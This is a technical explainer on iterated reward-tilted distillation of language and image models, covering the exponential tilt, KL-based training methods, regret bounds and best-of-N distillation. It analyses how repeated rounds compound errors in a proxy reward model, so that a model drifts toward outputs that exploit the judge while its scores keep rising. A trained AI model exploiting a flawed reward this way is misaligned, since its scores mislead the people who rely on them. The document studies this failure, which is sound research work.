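# Iterated reward-tilted distillation and when it drifts toward exploiting the reward model

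## What one round of reward-tilted distillation does

Reward-tilted distillation trains a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, to produce outputs that score higher on an automatic measure of quality. Each round reweights the outputs the model already produces, making high-scoring ones more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and then trains the model to reproduce the reweighted mixture. Developers can repeat the process, starting each round from the model that the previous one produced. The reweighting has a simple exact formula. Most problems arise because the automatic measure never exactly matches the quality developers want and because the training step only approximates the formula.

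### Policies, rewards and distance

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token at random with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the text so far. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole reply. For a given prompt, the model is therefore a probability distribution π(y) over complete replies y. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats language models this way. In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that trains systems by scoring what they do, such a model is called a policy. Everything below applies to each prompt separately, so the formulas omit the prompt.

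A reward model is a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number, r(y). In the usual recipe, people compare pairs of texts and the network learns to predict which one they prefer. Its score is the proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward V(y), the quality people actually want, which Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe as often latent. The reason for using a stand-in is mostly cost. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the example of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note: nobody can afford that review for every training sample, so a language model acts as judge instead. (Experiments on the gap between r and V often have the same problem, and let a larger "gold" reward model play the part of V.)

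Simply maximising r is a bad idea even when r is perfect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy by that standard puts all its probability on the single top-scoring reply, so a model that could write many good answers ends up with one. Training therefore needs a second term that charges for moving away from the current model, and the standard charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

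$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL(p‖q) is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under p than under q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the new model always gives one reply, to which the old model gave probability 1/10, then KL(new‖old) is log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ, and this difference distinguishes two of the training methods below.

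### The exponential tilt

Write π_t for the model after t rounds, with π_0 the starting model. A round looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

Here π_t is the reference model from which the penalty measures distance, and η is the step size. A large η weakens the penalty, so the model can move far from π_t in one round.

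The maximiser has a closed form, and a short piece of algebra finds it. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reply's probability by exp(η r(y)) and dividing by whatever constant makes the total equal one:

$$q_t(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}$$

This is the exponential tilt of π_t. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\frac1\eta\log\frac{q_t(y)}{\pi_t(y)}+\frac1\eta\log Z$$

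Now substitute this for r in J. The terms containing log π_t cancel, and what remains is

$$J(\pi)=\frac1\eta\log Z-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q_t)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only at π = q_t, so the tilt is the unique best policy, with value (1/η) log Z. Every other policy falls short of this value by exactly (1/η) times its KL divergence to the tilted distribution. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states the identity in the same η notation. Dandapanthula and colleagues include a proof, but write β for η. Khalaf and colleagues write λ for η, and Korbak and colleagues write β for 1/η. Here β means only the strength of a separate penalty for leaving the fixed starting model π_0.

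For example, suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and proxy rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let η = 1. The tilt multiplies the probabilities by 1, e and e², and after renormalising they are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Expected reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.30 nats, so the net value (reward minus divergence) is 0.77. Leaving the probabilities unchanged gives a net value of 0.5. Always answering C gives the highest reward, 2, but the divergence is 2.3 nats, so the net value is −0.30.

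The tilted model always does at least as well as the current model on the proxy reward r. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) derives this from Jensen's inequality, which makes (1/η) log Z at least as large as the current model's expected reward. The guarantee does not extend to V.

Several other properties follow from the formula. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the tilted distribution, because Z cancels it. Two replies with equal rewards keep their relative odds, however much they differ in other ways. A reply with probability zero stays at zero, so tilting can only change the probabilities of replies the model could already produce.

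The exponential comes from the choice of penalty. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) swap the arguments of the KL term and get a multiplier proportional to 1/(c − r(y)) instead, where c is a normalising constant. Outputs with equal rewards still get equal multipliers.

### Why the model has to learn the tilt

Given a formula for the ideal policy, one might hope to use it directly and skip the training. The obstacle is that a language model chooses tokens one at a time, while the reward exists only for finished replies. Under the tilt, the probability of the next token a is

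$$q_t(a\mid \text{prefix})=\pi_t(a\mid\text{prefix})\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta r}\mid\text{prefix},a]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta r}\mid\text{prefix}]}$$

where each expectation runs over every way π_t might finish the text. Khalaf and colleagues make the point with the denominator, a sum over all continuations of the prefix, whose number grows exponentially with the length still to come. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens left to write, there are about 10^470 of them.

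When the reward has a known maximum r_max, one can sample exactly from q_t by drawing a reply y from π_t, keeping it with probability exp(η(r(y) − r_max)), and otherwise trying again. In the three-reply example this keeps 29 per cent of draws. But as η grows, the share falls toward the probability of the best reply under π_t, which is 10 per cent in the example and vanishingly small for a long text. The discarded drafts also use computation at every query. Fine-tuning moves that computation into training, as Dai and Du (2026) observe in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. Distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another distribution, is this kind of fine-tuning with q_t as the target.

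### Three ways to distil it

Fitting reward-weighted samples is closest to ordinary supervised training. It minimises KL(q_t‖π_θ), the "forward" divergence, where π_θ is the model in training. Apart from a constant, this means maximising the average log-probability that π_θ gives to outputs drawn from q_t. Such draws are unavailable, but draws from π_t will do if each one counts in proportion to exp(η r(y)). So the procedure is to sample a batch of replies per prompt from the frozen π_t, score them, divide each exponential weight by the prompt's total, and maximise

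$$\sum_i w_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta r(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\eta r(y_j)}}$$

One round takes prompts, samples and scores and produces an updated model. The reward model can be a black box, and the whole fit uses one batch of samples. If ten samples in the example were six As, three Bs and one C, the single C would carry 34 per cent of the weight. That weight is correct, but it makes the fit depend heavily on one sample.

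Policy gradient goes the other way round and minimises the "reverse" divergence, KL(π_θ‖q_t). By the identity above, this is the same problem as maximising J, so the trainer never has to compute q_t or Z. It samples replies from π_θ itself, scores them, and follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\Big(r(y)-\tfrac1\eta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

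The bracket is the proxy reward minus a penalty for making the reply likelier than it was under π_t. The bracket also depends on θ, but *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) shows that the extra term from this dependence vanishes, leaving a standard policy gradient. The inputs are prompts, the two models' log-probabilities and scored samples, which the trainer must keep refreshing because π_θ changes as it learns. Dai and Du describe PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, as a clipped variant of this update.

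If π_θ could match q_t exactly, minimizing the divergence in either direction would give the same model. Otherwise, the two directions penalize different errors. The forward divergence averages over the target's outputs, so it heavily penalizes omitting outputs the target produces. The reverse divergence averages over the model's own outputs, so it penalizes producing outputs that are rare under the target and penalizes omissions less.

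*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that, in a two-part mixture of old and new behaviour, forward-KL training eliminates the old part while reverse-KL training keeps it. However, the theorem's forward objective uses data from the new behaviour only, while the reverse objective's target also includes the old. Reward-weighted samples come from π_t, which includes the old behaviour, so the theorem isn't a strong reason to avoid the weighted fit here.

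Matching log-probability ratios starts from an observation about the policy gradient's bracket. At π_θ = q_t it equals (1/η) log Z for every reply, the same constant throughout. One can therefore train directly for constancy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, do so by drawing K outputs for one prompt and subtracting the group average from both the rewards and the log-ratios. The unknown log Z is identical across the group, so it cancels. With ℓ_i = log(π_θ(y_i)/π_t(y_i)) and bars for group averages, the loss to minimise is

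$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\Big[(r(y_i)-\bar r)-\tfrac1\eta(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\Big]^2$$

Each round takes a group of scored outputs per prompt, plus both models' log-probabilities for them. It produces a model whose log-ratios differ between outputs by η times the difference in reward. In the example, C's log-ratio should exceed A's by exactly 2. The outputs need not come from the current model; a mixture or a store of old samples also works. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, relies on the same cancellation.

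Two details affect how to interpret results from this last method. Zhu and colleagues cannot compute exact log-probabilities for image generators, so they instead compare how well each model removes noise from the picture. They also divide the rewards by their standard deviation within each group. This makes the effective step size, in raw reward units, larger on prompts where all the outputs score about the same, and where score differences presumably mean least.

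### Where the method comes from

The reweight-and-refit pattern is older than language models. Building on 1997 work by Dayan and Hinton, Peters and Schaal (2007) used the pattern to control simulated robot arms in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. Their method tried some motor commands, weighted each by an exponential function of its reward, refit the controller by weighted regression, and repeated the process. Training took about two hours for a three-jointed arm and about six for a seven-jointed one. The algorithm could also adjust the rate inside the exponential, which corresponds to η, and on a toy problem this made convergence four times as fast.

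Expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaced the weights with search. A tree search guided by the current policy finds better moves, and the policy then learns to imitate them. In 2023, *RAFT* and ReST applied this pattern to large generative models. *RAFT* fine-tunes on the highest-scoring of K samples for each prompt, while ReST, from Gulcehre and colleagues, fine-tunes on samples above a reward threshold and raises the threshold as training proceeds.

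Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, place all of these methods in one framework and test a simplified ReST on mathematics and coding problems, fine-tuning only on the correct replies. With rewards of 0 or 1, this is the limit of the exponential tilt as η goes to infinity, because the wrong replies' share of the weight goes to zero. They start each fit from the base model instead of the latest one, which gave similar scores on the trained tasks and much better transfer to others.

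Exponential tilts are now common as explicit training targets. Zhu and colleagues used theirs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, raising its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.93. GenEval tests whether pictures contain the objects a prompt asks for. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies the tilt to both the random noise a fast image generator starts from and the finished images. For language models, *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* tilts a teacher model's distribution by a reward before the student learns it, and OAPL, which Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyse, tilts a frozen reference policy.

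### The loop

Put together, the procedure needs a starting model π_0, a proxy reward r, a set of prompts, a step size η and a number of rounds T. For t = 0, 1, …, T − 1:

1. Freeze the current model π_t.
2. Draw outputs for each prompt and score them with r.
3. Train a copy of the model toward the tilt q_t ∝ π_t exp(η r), by weighted fitting, policy gradient or ratio matching.
4. Call the result π_{t+1}.

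None of these steps uses the true reward V. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a stylised case in which a model almost always produces a good reply and rarely a bad one, and the judge scores the good reply correctly but overrates the bad ones. Suppose bad replies make up 1 per cent of outputs, and the judge scores them one point above the good reply when they belong one point below. The judge is then exactly right on 99 per cent of outputs, but a single round at η = 1 still multiplies the odds of a bad reply by e. This raises the share of bad replies from 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent, an increase that a modest evaluation could easily miss.

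## How the tilt accumulates and what regret bounds guarantee

In the example of the overrated replies, each further round at η = 1 multiplies the odds of a bad reply by e. Bad replies make up about 7 per cent of the output after two rounds and 60 per cent after five, while the judge's average score rises every round. The standard convergence theorems for the method rely on this same compounding.

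### Unrolling the recursion

Suppose that every round reproduces its target exactly and that the proxy reward r never changes. Then π_1 is proportional to π_0 exp(ηr), π_2 is proportional to π_1 exp(ηr), and the exponential factors multiply. After T rounds

$$\pi_T(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad \lambda=\eta T,\qquad Z(\lambda)=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

The cumulative tilt λ is the sum of the step sizes over all rounds, and their order makes no difference. Ten exact rounds at η = 0.1 produce the same model as one round at η = 1.

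The policy obtained by tilting π_0 with strength λ also maximises expected reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from π_0. So T rounds that each penalise KL divergence from the latest model with weight 1/η produce the same policy as a single run that penalises KL divergence from π_0 with weight 1/(ηT), which is T times weaker than the penalty in the training configuration.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, February 2026) makes this point about training runs that periodically reset the reference model, where k rounds under a penalty β amount to one run under β/k. (Their β is 1/η in this report.) In their experiments, the proxy reward roughly followed the prediction, but the gold reward did not. Zhu and colleagues derived the same formula in March 2026 to explain why image generators trained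 against a moving reference are prone to reward hacking. They also show that as λ grows, the model's probability concentrates on the outputs with the highest proxy reward.

The condition that r stays fixed can easily fail even when the reward model is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues divide each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which shrinks as the model concentrates on high-scoring outputs. The tilt, measured in raw reward units, should therefore grow faster than linearly in the number of rounds.

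### How fast the reward and the divergence grow

Write π_λ for the starting model tilted by λ, and E_λ and Var_λ for averages and variances under it. The derivative of log Z(λ) is E_λ[r], so differentiating the logarithm of the unrolled formula gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log\pi_\lambda(y)=r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]$$

A reply becomes more probable while its score is above the current average and less probable once the average has overtaken it. Multiplying both sides by π_λ(y) r(y) and summing over replies gives the growth law for the proxy reward:

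$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]=\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)$$

For the divergence, start from KL(π_λ‖π_0) = λE_λ[r] − log Z(λ), which follows from substituting the tilt into the definition. Differentiating produces E_λ[r] + λVar_λ(r) − E_λ[r], and the averages cancel:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_0)=\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)$$

Dividing the second law by the first shows that the next unit of proxy reward adds λ nats of divergence. Early gains therefore add little divergence, and the amount added per unit of reward grows in proportion to the tilt already applied.

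For the three replies A, B and C from before, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the numbers are as follows.

| λ | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Variance of reward | KL from π_0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 0.39 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
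| 5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2.18 |

Reply B's probability rises at first and then falls, because the average proxy reward passes B's score of 1 just before λ = 1. The variance also rises before it falls, so the average reward grows faster early on. It levels off only when the model almost always produces C, where the divergence approaches log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats.

If the rewards of outputs drawn from π_0 follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, everything has a closed form. Tilting a Gaussian shifts its mean and leaves its variance alone, so

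$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]=m+\lambda s^2,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{\lambda^2s^2}{2}$$

Doubling the number of rounds doubles the reward gain and quadruples the divergence. In terms of the divergence, the gain is s√(2 KL). A reward with a maximum can't follow this law indefinitely. In the three-reply example, the Gaussian formula gives a reward of 2.75 at λ = 5, but the highest possible score is 2. For small λ, the formulas hold approximately for any reward with a finite range, with s² as the starting variance. At λ = 1, they give a reward of 0.95 and a divergence of 0.23 nats, while the true values are 1.06 and 0.30.

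The Gaussian case also shows that a developer who logs only the divergence between consecutive models will badly underestimate how far the model has moved from π_0. Each round moves the model by η²s²/2 nats from the previous one. With s = 1 and η = 0.2, that is 0.02 nats per round, which sums to 0.2 nats over ten rounds. The divergence from π_0 after ten rounds is 2 nats, ten times that sum, because it grows with the square of the number of rounds.

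The penalised objective gives no warning either. With a penalty of weight 1/λ toward π_0, its maximum is (1/λ) log Z(λ). *Gradient Ascent for Active Exploration in Bandit Problems* (2019) shows that the derivative of this maximum with respect to λ is KL(π_λ‖π_0)/λ², which is never negative. So as the tilt accumulates, the proxy reward and the optimal penalised objective both keep rising, whatever happens to the true reward.

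### The same update under other names

Other fields used this update long before anyone fine-tuned a language model with it. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) describes a gambler who splits his stake for each horse race among several friends who bet for him. He wants to finish the season almost as well off as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend. The paper's algorithm, Hedge, keeps a weight for each friend and after every race multiplies it by b^loss, where the constant b and the loss are both between 0 and 1. If b = exp(−η) and the loss is 1 − r, the multiplier is exp(ηr) times a constant, which normalising removes.

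In distillation, the possible replies correspond to the friends, each round to a race, and the policy to how the gambler splits his stake. Hedge allows unequal starting weights, which Freund and Schapire treat as a prior. Here the prior is π_0. Their bound is strongest for the options that start with the most weight.

Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace related rules back to game theory in the early 1950s and describe how researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory kept rediscovering them. Their main version multiplies each weight by a linear factor, which is 1 + ηr when written in terms of rewards. This factor agrees with exp(ηr) to first order, so the two updates are nearly the same for small steps, and their bounds differ only in detail.

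In optimisation, the same rule is called entropic mirror descent (or ascent, when maximising a reward). Each step of ordinary gradient ascent maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty on squared distance from the current point. Mirror ascent allows other penalties, and with the KL divergence as the penalty, each step maximises the objective J from the first section. The linear approximation is exact here because expected reward is already linear in the probabilities.

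Mirror descent has two forms, called greedy and lazy in *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018). The greedy form tilts the latest distribution by the latest reward, as iterated distillation does. The lazy form tilts π_0 each round by the sum of all rewards so far. With a constant step size and no restriction on the available distributions, the two forms give the same result, which is the unrolled recursion in a more general setting. They can differ when the step size changes, or when the model can represent only some distributions and each round has to use the nearest one.

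Reinforcement learning reached the update by a third route. An ordinary policy gradient follows the direction in parameter space that raises expected reward fastest. Kakade's natural policy gradient, from 2001, first multiplies that direction by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in the parameters changes the policy's probabilities. Take a softmax policy with one free parameter θ_y per reply, so that π(y) is proportional to exp(θ_y), and let A(y) = r(y) − E_π[r] be the reply's advantage over the average. The ordinary gradient and the Fisher matrix are

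$$g(y)=\pi(y)A(y),\qquad F(y,y')=\pi(y)\big(\mathbf 1[y=y']-\pi(y')\big)$$

Multiplying F by the vector A gives g, whose entries are π(y)A(y), because the average of A under π is zero. So A is the natural gradient, up to a constant that normalising removes. The step θ ← θ + ηA multiplies each probability by exp(ηA(y)) before normalising, which is the exponential tilt.

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), Agarwal and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for tasks with many successive decisions and note that the result is the multiplicative-weights update. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the same form for problems in which later rewards count as much as earlier ones. According to *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), Neu and colleagues had already connected exponential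 weights to the widely used algorithms PPO and TRPO, PPO's predecessor, in 2017.

The inverse Fisher matrix makes a large difference to rare replies. In the three-reply example, the advantages are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a natural gradient step changes the parameters in those proportions. The ordinary gradient multiplies each advantage by the reply's probability, giving −0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, so it pushes B and C up equally even though C's advantage is three times B's. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in long sequential problems, the number of ordinary gradient steps needed can grow doubly exponentially with the effective length of the task. This happens when the best action's probability gets too close to zero. Natural policy gradient has a bound that does not depend on the number of states or actions.

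The theorems below apply to rounds that come close to reaching q_t. At the start of a round, the model in training equals π_t, so the KL penalty has zero gradient. A developer who takes a single gradient step per round and then updates the reference is therefore doing ordinary policy gradient, with no exponential tilt.

### A guarantee for a fixed reward

Both guarantees compare the trained model with an arbitrary fixed policy π\*. Let D = KL(π\*‖π_0) be the divergence of π\* from the starting model π_0.

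For a fixed reward, the algebra that located the tilt gives, for every policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac1\lambda\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac1\lambda\log Z(\lambda)-\frac1\lambda\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

Write this once for π\* and once for π_T, and subtract:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_T}[r]=\frac{D-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\|\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_T)}{\lambda}\ \le\ \frac{D}{\lambda}$$

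The inequality holds because the two dropped divergences are never negative. After T exact rounds, the model's expected proxy reward is at most D/(ηT) below that of π\*. The bound applies to the final model, which is the one developers deploy. It also holds on average over prompts, with D averaged in the same way.

To see what D measures, suppose the comparator π\* draws from π_0 but keeps only outputs from a set that has probability p under π_0. Then D = log(1/p), so D = 5 corresponds to keeping about one output in 148. If those are the highest-scoring outputs, the theorem guarantees that at λ = 50 the model's average proxy reward is within 0.1 of the average over the best 1/148 of the original outputs. The guarantee is the same for 50 rounds at η = 1 and 500 rounds at η = 0.1, because with exact updates and a fixed reward, the number of rounds matters only through λ. The reason to use many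 rounds is that a real model can learn a small tilt more reliably than a large one.

The bound can be loose. In the three-reply example, if π\* always answers C, then D = 2.3. At λ = 5 the bound D/λ is 0.46, but the true gap is 0.02. When the number of replies is finite and one scores clearly higher than the rest, the gap eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves convergence at such a geometric rate for softmax natural policy gradient with any constant step size. But that factor depends on the margin between the best score and the next best. For long texts, where huge numbers of replies score almost the same, D/λ is probably more informative than the geometric rate.

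Sequential problems need an extra term. There the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards, so the effective reward changes as the policy does. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues bounds the gap by

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}$$

where |𝒜| is the number of available actions and γ < 1 is the factor by which each step of delay discounts a reward. The first term is D/λ for a uniform starting policy, since no comparator is more than log|𝒜| nats from uniform. The second pays for the changing values. Treating a whole reply as one action, as here, makes it unnecessary.

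### A guarantee for rewards that change

Now suppose the reward is a different function r_t in each round, with values between 0 and 1. This can happen if someone retrains the reward model between rounds, or if a judge scores replies relative to the current model's other outputs. The reward may also depend on π_t. Freund and Schapire allow this, and Arora and colleagues let an adversary choose each round's losses with full knowledge of the current distribution.

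With changing rewards there is no single best score to converge to, so the theory bounds the regret, the total reward lost compared with using π\* in every round:

$$\text{Regret}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_t]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r_t]\big)$$

The proof tracks how far π\* is from the current model. By the tilt formula, log(π_{t+1}/π_t) equals ηr_t − log Z_t, where Z_t is that round's normalising constant. Averaging over π\* gives

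$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_t]-\log Z_t$$

The remaining job is to bound log Z_t, and the growth laws do it. Regarded as a function of the tilt within the round, log Z_t starts at 0, has initial slope E_{π_t}[r_t], and has a second derivative equal to a variance. A quantity confined to [0, 1] has variance at most 1/4. Integrating twice,

$$\log Z_t\ \le\ \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r_t]+\frac{\eta^2}{8}$$

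This is Hoeffding's lemma. Substituting it into the previous line, dividing by η and adding up the rounds makes all the intermediate divergences cancel, which leaves

$$\text{Regret}\ \le\ \frac{D-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_T)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}\ \le\ \frac D\eta+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

Van der Hoeven and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers changing step sizes and infinite sets of options. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) gives the bound as D/η plus η/2 times the sum of each round's largest squared reward magnitude. For rewards in [0, 1], subtracting 1/2 from every reward leaves the update unchanged and halves the largest magnitude, which makes the second term four times smaller and recovers the 1/8.

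As η grows, the first term falls because the learner reaches a good comparator sooner, and the second rises because the learner overreacts to each round's reward, which the next round may reverse. If the rewards span a range R instead of 1, the second term becomes ηTR²/8. R matters in practice because a reward model trained on human comparisons usually has no fixed output range. Multiplying its scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying η by ten, so values of η and λ from two experiments are comparable only if the reward scales are.

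Regret is an average over all the models in the sequence, so when the rewards change, low regret does not guarantee that the last model is good. Regret also compares the models' scores with π\*'s only on the rewards that actually occurred. If a developer retrains the reward model on the current policy's outputs, using π\* would have led to different rewards, which the theorem does not cover.

### The recommended step size and the tilt it produces

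Setting the two terms of the bound equal minimises their sum:

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8D}{T}},\qquad \text{Regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{DT}{2}},\qquad \lambda=\eta T=\sqrt{8DT}$$

For D = 5 and T = 100, the best step size is 0.63. Total regret is then at most 15.8, or 0.16 per round, and the cumulative tilt reaches 63. Freund and Schapire's original bound for the same case, with 148 equally weighted options so that log N = 5, is about 37. Later analysis has cut the bound by more than half, but it still grows with the square root of T. Freund and Schapire note that no algorithm can improve on the square-root term by more than a constant factor in general, although average regret falls much faster when the best option has almost no loss.

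With D = 5, longer runs look like this:

| Rounds T | Step size η | Bound on average regret | Cumulative tilt λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.26 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 63 |
| 400 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 126 |
| 1600 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 253 |

The longer runs in the table use smaller steps but accumulate more tilt, because the step size falls as 1/√T while the number of rounds grows as T. The cumulative tilt λ therefore grows as √T, without limit. The bound on average regret is always 2D/λ, so halving it requires doubling the cumulative tilt.

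A tilt of 63 is very large for a reward between 0 and 1. It multiplies the odds of a reply over one that scores 0.1 lower by more than 500, even if the whole 0.1 is a scoring error. (When rewards change, the final model is π_0 tilted by η times the sum of the r_t, so the 63 applies to their average, and errors that differ between rounds partly cancel. An error that every r_t shares gets the full amount.)

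Decreasing the step size during training doesn't avoid this. *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) analyses a schedule that doesn't require knowing T in advance, with η_t = 2√(log n/t) for n options and a uniform start, and proves regret of at most √(T log n) at every T. In the lazy form, which applies the latest step size to the entire sum of rewards, the tilt on a fixed reward after T rounds is about 2√(T log n), so it still grows as √T. For the greedy form, the bound of van der Hoeven and colleagues gains a term when step sizes decrease, which can be large if the model has at some point given almost no probability to the outputs that π\* favours.

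No other schedule would help either if regret must vanish against every comparator. A fixed reward is a special case of a changing one, and at any finite λ the expected proxy reward is strictly below its maximum unless all outputs score the same. The average shortfall can therefore approach zero only if the tilt grows without limit. Penalizing departure from π_0 changes the aim, because the best policy then has a finite tilt. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves geometric convergence for an anchored update of this kind.

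### What the theorems assume

The least realistic assumption is that each update is exact. A neural network shares parameters across replies, so raising the probability of one reply changes the probabilities of others, and each update is fitted to a finite sample. Agarwal and colleagues extend their analysis to models with shared parameters by adding two error terms to the bound, one for limited samples and one for the fitted update's error in situations that arise under π\*. In their theorem for policies linear in a set of features, these terms do not shrink as T grows. More rounds reduce only the optimisation part of the bound, and the rest depends on the quality of each fit.

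The guarantees also require the starting model π_0 to give nonzero probability to every output π\* can produce. Otherwise, D is infinite and the bounds guarantee nothing. Even a finite D can be too large for the bounds to be useful. For a policy that always gives one particular 200-token reply, to which π_0 gives an average probability of 1/3 per token, D is 200 log 3 ≈ 220 nats. With rewards between 0 and 1, a gap can never exceed 1, so the bound D/λ is trivial until λ exceeds 220.

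Sampling makes the results worse than the formula suggests, because the exact tilt multiplies the probability of a rare good reply even if it has never been sampled, while a training run can only reward replies the model produces. Zhu and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. They note that when the pretrained model rarely shows a desired behaviour, the reward does little to develop it, and that continued training on the model's own outputs can narrow its range further.

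Every expectation in both theorems is an expectation of r. Ackermann and colleagues state that nothing about the true reward follows from the unrolled formula, and the same is true of the regret bounds. Neither proof assumes that r came from human preferences or is related to quality. If r were the share of words in a reply that are adjectives, π_T would still come within D/λ of any comparator, and 100 rounds at the recommended step size would still produce a tilt of 63 toward adjectives.

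## Repeating best-of-N distillation

Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs for a prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. It uses only the order of the scores, whereas the exponential tilt depends on their scale. Because this requires N generations per query, developers often train a model to produce outputs like the selected ones in a single draw. They can then repeat the process starting from the new model.

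### A tilt by rank

For a reply y, let F(y) be the share of π_0's outputs that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the share that score strictly lower. All N draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. If no two replies have equal scores, y wins exactly when the first event happens and the second does not:

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N=\pi_0(y)\,F(y)^{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{F^-(y)}{F(y)}\right)^{i-1}$$

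The second form is the first theorem in *BOND* (best-of-N distillation) by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024). It follows from factoring the difference of powers, because F(y) − F⁻(y) = π_0(y). In the example with replies A, B and C, best-of-2 changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.36, 0.45 and 0.19.

The sum in the formula always lies between 1 and N. When each individual reply is rare, as with long texts, F⁻ and F almost coincide and the sum is close to N for nearly every reply. It then cancels in the normalisation, leaving

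$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{(N-1)\log F(y)}$$

This is an exponential tilt with the logarithm of the reply's rank in place of the reward and N − 1 in place of η. Any increasing rescaling of the scores leaves every F(y), and therefore the best-of-N distribution, unchanged. So N, unlike η, has the same meaning for reward models with different output ranges.

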